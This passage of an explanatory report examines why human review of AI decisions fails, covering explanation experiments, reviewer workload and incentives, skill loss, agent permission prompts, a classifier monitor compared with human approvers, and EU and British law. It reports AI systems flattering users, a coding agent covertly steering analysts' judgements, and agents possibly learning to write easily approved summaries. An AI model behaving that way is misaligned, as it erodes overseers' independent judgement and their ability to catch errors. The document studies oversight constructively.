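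The rationales mostly applied real diagnostic criteria to features that were only partly present, and seldom invented anything. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, with the rationale that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A dermatologist would know how much asymmetry suggests melanoma, but someone without training can see only that the mole is a little lopsided, so checking the statement makes the wrong answer more convincing to them. According to *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT IMES's summary of the study, non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

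Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list to choose from. Their accuracy was 11.5% unaided and rose by about 21 points with AI. Written rationales helped least, adding 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for a prediction alone, but this difference could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, its advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it.

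Xu and colleagues conclude that medical training protects people from bad explanations. But the physicians may have seemed protected because they initially named the right disease only about one time in nine, which left few right answers for bad advice to change to wrong ones. The conclusion about training has some support, because 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Still, training did not protect the physicians completely. The share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher among physicians who saw a written rationale before making their own diagnosis than among those who made their diagnosis first.

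The rationales did help the physicians judge when they were likely to be right. Their confidence was only weakly correlated with their accuracy when they worked alone (0.08), but moderately correlated when they had rationales (0.49). A physician who can tell when she is likely to be wrong can ask a colleague, and measuring only her own accuracy would miss that benefit.

GPT-4V, now an old model, wrote these rationales, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have given the text a confident tone. Newer models may write more careful explanations, but they can also write more convincing explanations for wrong answers.

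### Screening proposals that nobody can verify

For some decisions, even experts have no answer to check against. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied one such decision in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, working with MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with social aims. They asked 228 people, 72 of them experts connected with the programme, to screen 48 real proposals for improving health equity. Screeners either worked alone, saw GPT-4's pass or fail verdict on the proposal, or saw the verdict with a written rationale. Some criteria were objective, concerning measurable facts, while others depended on personal judgement.

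The rationales did not significantly change how often people followed the AI on objective criteria. On subjective criteria, people followed it 12 percentage points more often with a rationale than without, and experts were as susceptible as the rest. This fits well with the account based on the effort of checking. A screener can check a factual claim against the proposal, but she has no similar way to check a well-written paragraph about an idea's lack of promise.

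In the mouse data, screeners who clicked more on the AI's advice to fail a proposal on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially when the advice came with a rationale. They may have found mistakes by checking, but it is equally possible that they already disagreed and were looking for reasons. Their overrides also weren't necessarily correct.

It is less clear whether the rationales made decisions worse, because later accounts of the experiment differ. Lane and colleagues analyse 3,002 screening decisions in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025). They report that people with either kind of AI advice outperformed those without any, and that rationales brought no further improvement. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that a 2026 version compares the decisions with those of an independent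 expert panel and finds that verdicts alone improved them but verdicts with rationales did not. With rationales, screeners rejected more proposals that the panel would have advanced.

This happened because people were especially likely to follow advice to reject. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), a technology company's summary, reports that people agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time whether or not its advice included a rationale, compared with 54% for people who never saw the advice. If those figures are right, rationales barely changed how often people agreed overall but must have changed which verdicts they agreed with. An organisation that monitored only the rate of agreement would therefore have missed the problem.

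In an early screening round, rejecting a good idea is probably worse than accepting a weak one, since a later round can still remove the weak one. In fraud detection, an explanation that made reviewers more willing to stop a suspicious payment might be useful. The expert panel is also a debatable standard. Four people's opinion of an untested idea has some value, but some of the "good" proposals might have failed anyway.

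### Puzzles made of shapes and puzzles made of words

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it explained its answers in fluent prose, and 37.5% when it gave only probabilities. Cohen, Feng and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion from these figures than most people who quote them, often as an argument against explanations.

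The experiment used visual puzzles in which a person works out which shape completes a pattern. Each participant solved ten with the help of an AI that answered six correctly. Twenty students saw written explanations, and another twenty saw the probability that the AI assigned to each option. The AI was wrong four times per student, so each group had 80 chances to correct an error. The students who saw explanations corrected 13 errors, and those who saw probabilities corrected 30. The differences in error correction across all four kinds of AI support just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

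A larger sample might well confirm the difference, but it wouldn't show that explanations caused it. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, while the probabilities came from a small network trained on these puzzles. The two systems could make different mistakes, some easier to spot than others. Accuracy barely differed between the two groups, at about 57% and 60.5%, because the group with explanations followed more of the right answers.

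According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), Cohen and colleagues first called their paper "The Persuasion Paradox" and stated in it that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance. In August 2026, they changed the title and removed the word "persuasion" from the text.

Another of their experiments separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Twenty-seven students solved a puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the AI's answer (3.7 to 3.6) and rose to 3.8 after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, students were correct about 34% of the time both before and after reading the explanation. In this experiment,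 the explanations made students more confident but no more accurate, and neither helped them catch the AI's errors nor led them to accept more of them.

Cohen and colleagues repeated the comparison with logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and got very different results. Eighty students took part, twenty in each group, and the AI again answered six out of ten questions correctly. The spoiling rates below are calculated from how often students accepted the AI's correct answers.

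| What students saw | Correction rate | Spoiling rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 27.5% | 37.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 35.0% | 45.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 36.2% | 31.7% | 55.5% |
| With an AI explanation | 47.5% | 10.8% | 72.5% |

Students who read the AI's explanations caught more of its mistakes and wrongly overruled fewer of its correct answers. Heatmaps had the same two effects in the factory. These students were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%, but they still missed more than half of its mistakes.

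The contrast between the puzzles makes sense if explanations help when reviewers can check them. An LSAT question is a short text, so a reader can compare each step of a written argument with the sentence it relies on. To test a verbal description of shapes, the reader has to turn it back into a picture, which means doing much of the puzzle herself. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar reason, but note that they can't isolate the cause because the experiments also used different models and explanations.

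However, the LSAT result fits poorly with Fok and Weld's classification. They listed an earlier experiment on logical reasoning among those whose explanations did not allow verification. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that experiment, and these helped much less than ChatGPT-5's explanations. Whether a person can check an argument evidently depends on how it is written as well as on its subject. This makes the account based on checking effort harder to apply in advance, because a designer can't tell from the subject alone whether explanations will help.

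Probabilities are quick to read, but they were useful only when they varied with the AI's chance of being right. In the visual puzzles, the network often spread its probability over several options, which could warn people that its answer might be wrong. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 frequently gave wrong answers a probability close to 100%, which did not help people spot those errors.

### Explanations that answer questions or adapt to the reader

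A fixed explanation may not address a reviewer's particular doubt, so some designers let the reviewer ask about it. Two of the five successes in Fok and Weld's list were experiments that let people question the system. The conversational guide in *Explanation Navigator* also helped people notice what an explanation had left out. But in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, talking to an AI system that argued for an assigned statement did not help people find the truth.

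How the reviewer can use the replies probably matters more than the conversation itself. If she asks which lender reported the missed payments, she gets a name and can phone that lender. If she asks why the applicant is a bad risk, she gets another paragraph like the last one. Each question makes checking take longer, so a conversation has to expose more errors than a fixed explanation to be worthwhile.

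A system could also select explanations to suit the person. Xu and colleagues propose giving clinicians a short rationale in routine cases, and similar cases or conflicting features when their diagnosis differs from the AI's. For the public, they suggest similar images, which should encourage people to compare instead of accepting a story. Their results give limited support for showing the public similar images, which misled people less than written rationales did but more than a prediction with no explanation.

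Selecting which factors to show can also make an explanation easier to accept but worse at exposing errors, if the system chooses whatever the reader will find sensible. Suppose the bank's model has learned to mark down people who apply on paper, and the bank limits its explanations to the factors that reviewers consider relevant. The reviewer would see income and missed payments, but not the paper application, which could have alerted her to the error.

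A wrong explanation can also make people's decisions worse when the machine's advice is right. Cohen and colleagues cite work by Spitzer and others on this problem, which they call the misinformation effect. In the loan case, suppose that the missed payments are real and the refusal is justified, but a language model writes that the applicant's income is too low. The reviewer sees that his income is fine, concludes that the system has made a mistake, and grants the loan. Her check took little effort and exposed a real error, but the error was in the explanation. Faithfulness therefore matters more to reviewers than Fok and Weld allow. In a maze, a person shown a bad path loses only the time it takes to solve the maze, but a reviewer who can't work out the right answer herself may take a bad reason as proof of a bad decision.

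Finally, reviewers may choose not to see an explanation. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They could find out why an AI system rated one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender had influenced the rating. Many chose not to, particularly when their bonus depended on the loans being repaid. For them, seeing an explanation risked learning something that might oblige them to give up money.

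### Conditions compared

The results below come from different AI systems that make different mistakes, so the size of an effect in one row is a poor predictor of its size in another. "Caught" means the person ended with the right answer after the AI gave a wrong one.

| Task | Reviewers | Explanation | Effect on catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding defects in electronic products | Factory workers | Heatmap | Better: 96.9% caught, 86.4% without it |
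| Finding lung lesions on X-rays | Radiologists | Heatmap | No better: 50.8% caught, 57.7% without it, though they spoiled fewer right outputs |
| Telling melanomas from moles | Public | Written rationale | Worse: accuracy fell 21.1 points when the AI was wrong, 14.6 without it |
| Naming a skin disease | Primary care physicians | Written rationale | No clear effect, with few right answers to lose |
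| Screening innovation proposals | Experts and community screeners | Written rationale | Worse for rejections: more promising proposals turned down |
| Visual puzzles | Students | Written rationale | Uncertain: 16.2% caught, 37.5% with probabilities instead |
| Logic questions | Students | Written rationale | Better: 47.5% caught, 27.5% without it |

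## Why does human review often fail in practice?

In most experiments on human review, participants have a manageable number of cases and no manager to answer to. At work, a reviewer may have a queue to clear, a manager who asks why she overrode the system, and little information beyond the system's own output. These conditions mostly make reviewers correct the system less often, so even a capable reviewer can end up correcting few of its mistakes.

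### Too little time per case

In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged claims where the treatment did not match the diagnoses on the insurer's list, and the doctors signed off the refusals in batches. Former employees said the doctors did this without opening patients' files. Cigna disputed the account and said the process was meant to speed up payment of routine claims.

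Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months. An insurer that wanted real review would have had to pay for those doctors or flag far fewer claims.

Reviewers need enough time to look at something that could show the machine to be wrong, and how long that takes depends on the task. The factory workers who inspected electronic products with heatmaps took about five seconds per image and caught nearly all of the AI's mistakes, because the evidence was in front of them. A doctor who has to open a medical record to find the evidence can't do so in 1.2 seconds.

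Overloaded reviewers may also pass the work to another machine. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. McClune blames the volume of work, though the contractors may have had other reasons.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, which may indicate that reviewers are paying less attention. It also warns that such measures amount to workplace surveillance and encourage reviewers to game them. For example, if a bank required at least three minutes per file, a reviewer could leave the file open without reading it.

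### No authority or incentive to disagree

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer-scored interview to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The foundation attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors.

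A system that is almost always right needs few overrides, but it is hard to believe that a short interview sorted more than 99% of people correctly. The clerks had formal authority to disagree but evidently saw little reason to use it.

The invented loan case shows why a sensible employee might behave this way. If the reviewer overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the bad loan has her name on it. If she confirms a wrong refusal, nobody at the bank ever finds out. Suppose a bad override costs her B, in reputation or bonus, and a good one earns her G. She gains by overriding only if her probability of being right, p, satisfies:

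p > B / (B + G)

If a bad override hurts a loan officer nine times as much as a good one helps her, she needs to be more than 90% sure that an applicant will repay before she overrides the machine's refusal. The bank loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan, so it would want her to override whenever she is more than 83% sure. She will therefore confirm some refusals that the bank would rather she reversed, and those applicants won't get the loan.

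Incentives also affect what reviewers choose to know, so giving them more information won't help if they are better off not reading it. In the lending experiment by Alex Chan described earlier, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores but only about 45% chose to see the explanations, according to Harvard's D3, a research institute.

McClune argues that workplaces penalise people who are willing to override machine decisions, even though the law calls for such reviewers. She offers no data on how common this is, but the clerks' fear of their supervisors fits her description.

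### No sign that the work matters

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to review at least five student conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The 159 students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, too many for anyone to follow in real time.

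The tutors had enough time and freedom, but they found the task repetitive and doubted that it achieved anything. One said that tutors "don't know whether it helps". They had reason to doubt it, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before letting it affect students, and the team used the feedback to change the assistant only once, in week nine.

The researchers then made six changes. Besides the change to the assistant itself, they let tutors filter conversations to find interesting ones, share them with each other, save them for later, message students, and receive comments on their own feedback. Tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best, and all but one reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards. Even so, they remained unsure whether their feedback mattered.

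The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Better screens can reveal such contradictions, but somebody in charge has to decide how much help a student should get. A bank's reviewers would have the same trouble if the bank hadn't told them whether it wanted to lend to more young people or to avoid defaults.

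Eight tutors on one course are weak evidence about reviewers in general, and they used the new screens for only about three weeks. Still, reviewers who can see that their corrections change nothing have a good reason to stop making them, and they would still have that reason in a bank or a benefits office, despite the stakes there.

### No independent information

A reviewer with time and authority still needs some basis for disagreeing. If everything she knows about a case comes from the machine, her agreement adds little. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial of how working with an AI agent affects experts' independence.

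Fifty professional analysts used the coding agent Claude Code to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommended expanding or ending the programme. They had to make four choices on which experts could reasonably differ, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. For each choice and for the final recommendation, a coin flip the analysts did not know about determined which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, adds that the agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

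Across the four choices, the analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

Afterwards, most participants accurately remembered what they had chosen, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

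The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The agent's direct push moved it by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found that the coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. They had not planned this analysis. They also registered their main analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun, according to KIberblick, though an effect of 72 points is too large for that to explain much of it.

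Both options in this trial were defensible, so nobody made a mistake by following the agent, and the result is not overreliance as normally defined. The analysts may even have done better work with the agent's help. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the trial, reports serious flaws in 6% of analyses with AI and 55% without, and median times of 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. All 50 analysts in the trial had the agent, so this comparison is less secure than the one based on coin flips.

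The trial's results are a problem mainly for checks that depend on a second opinion. Suppose a bank asks two reviewers to judge a borderline file separately, and both prepare with the same assistant. If each would be equally likely to decide either way without the assistant, they would agree half the time. If each follows the assistant's lean 86% of the time, they agree in 0.86² + 0.14², or 76%, of cases, so the bank would see more agreement without having any more evidence.

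When an organisation requires reviewers to justify each decision, they may repeat the machine's arguments as their own, so a written reason does not prove independent thought. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, makes a similar point about asking people how much they relied on AI, and suggests having the assistant list each judgement call and explain why an analyst might choose differently.

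Experience may not protect reviewers. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, and the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used it. In another study, estate agents were influenced by manipulated listing prices as much as students were, but largely denied it.

A better source of independence is evidence that reviewers get directly rather than through the machine, such as the calls that the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County heard. The loan reviewer could get such evidence by phoning the lender that reported the missed payments.

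### Loss of skill

Gaube and colleagues describe a dilemma in which using an AI system undermines the expertise people need to oversee it. They cite a study by Budzyń and others of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

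This was not an experiment, and the patients or the workload may also have changed. If the doctors did lose skill, they lost it within months. Such a loss would also be hard to notice while the AI worked well.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation". A machine takes over the routine cases that gave people practice and leaves them the rare failures, which need the most skill. The heart-sound trial suggests that doctors may not even notice when a failure has begun.

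The reviewer's correction and spoiling rates in the break-even condition can therefore get worse while the machine stays the same. A bank that measured them once, when its staff still remembered assessing loans by hand, might be relying on outdated figures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends having overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. This uses up some of the time that automation was meant to save, and the paper cites no trial showing how much practice is enough.

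### Blame that falls on the reviewer

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was on the loop, meant to take over if the system failed, but she was looking at her phone. Uber had earlier removed the second person from its test cars. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about their tendency to grow complacent. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

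Uber's safety driver deserved some of the blame for the crash, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had designed a job that people do badly, because attention drifts when nothing happens for a long time. The driver received the criminal penalty. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

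Blame can also make later review worse. An organisation that treats each failure as one employee's lapse has less reason to fix the workload or the screen. Reviewers who see a colleague punished may become more careful, or they may start doing whatever is easiest to defend. In a bank where confirming the AI's score counts as following procedure, confirming it is the easiest decision to defend.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

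The person who approves an agent's actions is usually its user. She wants the task finished, so she benefits from approving them, and approval prompts interrupt her work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that the overseer be someone who doesn't gain from approval, but this is impossible when a user works alone with an agent.

The reviewer also has to judge steps instead of a finished decision. Suppose an agent handles the hypothetical loan application and she approves each action. It asks to open a credit file, copy two missed payments into the application, calculate the score and draft a letter. Each request looks reasonable. But if the agent opens the file of another customer with the same name, only the first request contains the mistake, and she would have to check a date of birth to see it.

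In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. It described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the approval rate was 97%, according to Vonk's *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026). By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

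The 97% approval rate alone shows very little. If one request in a thousand were dangerous and the rest were unobjectionable, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. The rejected plans show that users do disagree when a question is worth their attention, though many of those users probably wanted a different approach and had no safety concern.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid professional testers. Midway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the prompt's text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The Chinese news report *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, from 华尔街见闻, gives the results in detail.

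| Who stopped the dangerous command | Commands stopped, of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| The tester | 143 (13.6%) |
| Anthropic's automatic classifier | 937 (89%) |
| The tester but not the classifier | 6 |
| The classifier but not the tester | 800 |

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 prompts. The classifier's rate did not depend on session length.

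The last two rows also show how little the human check would add to the classifier. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped 6 of those, or about 5%. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers were worse than usual at catching the commands that the classifier missed.

These testers worked in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. A full comparison would also count the harmless commands that the testers and the classifier each blocked. Among sessions from real use that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with human approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not clearly requested. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

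Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used the classifier by default. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes it as a second model that reviews actions in the user's place. The user can still step in, so for most actions she has moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Many users had already made this move, since a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

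Anthropic may have a commercial reason to make the figure look bad, because the figure supports a change that makes its product more convenient. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* presents longer autonomous work as a benefit. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Unless, makes the doubtful claim that Anthropic has the least commercial reason of any company to make the figure look bad. The experiment is still good evidence that asking people to approve everything wears them out, but it doesn't show that they should approve nothing.

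Unless proposes that people set limits in advance and let the system enforce them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also favours such limits, and suggests letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it all at once. For the loan, the reviewer might see one page with the applicant's name and date of birth beside those on the credit file. Reviewing plans is another way to ask fewer and better questions, but developers sometimes assume the agent will follow its plan. A person or an automated check must then compare the plan with the agent's actions.

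Careless approvals could also affect future agents if developers train models on what users approve. A tired user's approval would then count as a success, and the model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* presents this as a possibility but does not show that it has happened.

The paper also responds to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. This difference is real, but some users have adapted by turning off the authorisation prompts.

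### What the law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

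These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and decisions on benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, they will usually not cover someone who approves a coding agent's commands, because ordinary programming is not a listed high-risk use.

Under British public law, a public decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. Courts call this the Tameside duty, after a 1976 case about schools. It applies to a benefits office but not to a private bank. Courts give officials wide discretion over how much to inquire, and intervene only when the inquiry was unreasonably limited.

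| Cause of failure | EU AI Act | British duty to inquire |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Requires support for overseers, but sets no minimum time | Helps if haste left out an obviously necessary inquiry |
| No authority or incentive | Requires authority, but does not mention targets or bonuses | Does not address it |
| No independent information | Requires that overseers can interpret the output, but not that they see other evidence | Addresses it directly |
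| Loss of skill | Requires competence and training | Does not address it |
| Blame on the reviewer | Puts the duties on companies, but does not protect the employee | Puts the duty on the public body, but does not protect the employee |

The AI Act is mostly about what an overseer is able to do. A company might comply by appointing a trained reviewer with full authority to override the machine, but then give her 400 files a day and a bonus for clearing them. The duty to inquire is about what the decision-maker did in a particular case. An official who stopped someone's benefits because of a machine's warning, without opening the file that would have disproved it, could have broken the duty even if she was well trained.

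But the duty to inquire helps only after somebody goes to court, and most people affected by a bad decision won't. A regulator can enforce the AI Act without waiting for a victim, if it can tell whether oversight works. Gaube and colleagues warn that telling will be difficult, because nobody has turned the legal requirements into clear test criteria.

Article 14 generally requires at least two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, an especially sensitive use of AI. That could help if they really work separately. But in an example from hiring, Gaube and colleagues found that naming two overseers created a risk that each would leave the job to the other.

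### Organising oversight, or providing cover

Gaube and colleagues propose a framework that starts from the organisation instead of the individual reviewer. They ask whether overseers can get the information they need, notice what is relevant and interpret it correctly. They then ask whether overseers have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and whether intervening is practical in the time available. The organisation has to record its answers in a template for three layers of oversight: people who handle individual outputs, people who watch the system's performance over time, and people who enforce rules and contracts.

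This would expose some of the failures described above before they happened. A bank that filled in the template honestly would have to write that its reviewer has two minutes per file and no way to contact the lender that reported a missed payment. It could then give her the means to check, or stop counting her as a safeguard. The layers also help with errors that no single reviewer can see, such as a scorecard that slowly becomes less accurate. Gaube and colleagues applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it clarified who was responsible for what, but they did not test whether it reduced harm.

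*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) criticises research and Article 14 for concentrating on one person's relationship with one machine. Banks argues that professionals' ability to oversee AI depends on their relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people affected. AI may weaken relationships with colleagues, because someone who has a confident answer on screen has less reason to ask a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did.

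The tutors give Banks's argument some support. They had shared odd conversations privately before the researchers gave them a page for it, and they wanted more contact with the students. In the loan case, one phone call to the applicant would reveal more than any explanation of the score, and the reviewer could raise her doubts about the 7 points at a regular meeting with the scorecard's developers. But colleagues can also teach each other to trust a bad system, and Banks does not test her theory.

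Critics suspect that many organisations want a human in the loop mainly to protect themselves. Wilson and colleagues quote the researcher Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the resulting harm. They add that a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. This gave companies a reason to name a human whether or not that person did anything.

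The charge can apply even to an agency acting in good faith. It may believe that its clerks will catch mistakes, buy a less accurate system because of that belief, and never check whether they do. A good framework doesn't rule this out, since an organisation can fill in a template carelessly, just as a reviewer can approve a decision carelessly. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can be merely symbolic, and they define its effectiveness by how far it reduces harm. By that standard, the organisation has to produce evidence that its reviewers reduce harm.

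One way to get such evidence is to plant known errors, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls canaries, among the real cases. The bank can't know whether a refused applicant would have repaid, but it knows when it has put a stranger's missed payments into a test file. Suppose it plants 20 such files in a month and the reviewer catches 3. Her estimated correction rate for this kind of error is 15%, but with so few files the true rate could be from 3% to 38%. The bank could measure her spoiling rate in the same way, using sound files it has checked in advance.

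The bank would have to keep the test files from reaching real customers, and it should use the results to fix the job before it disciplines the reviewer. If she catches 3 test files when she has two minutes for each and 15 when she has ten, the workload was at fault.
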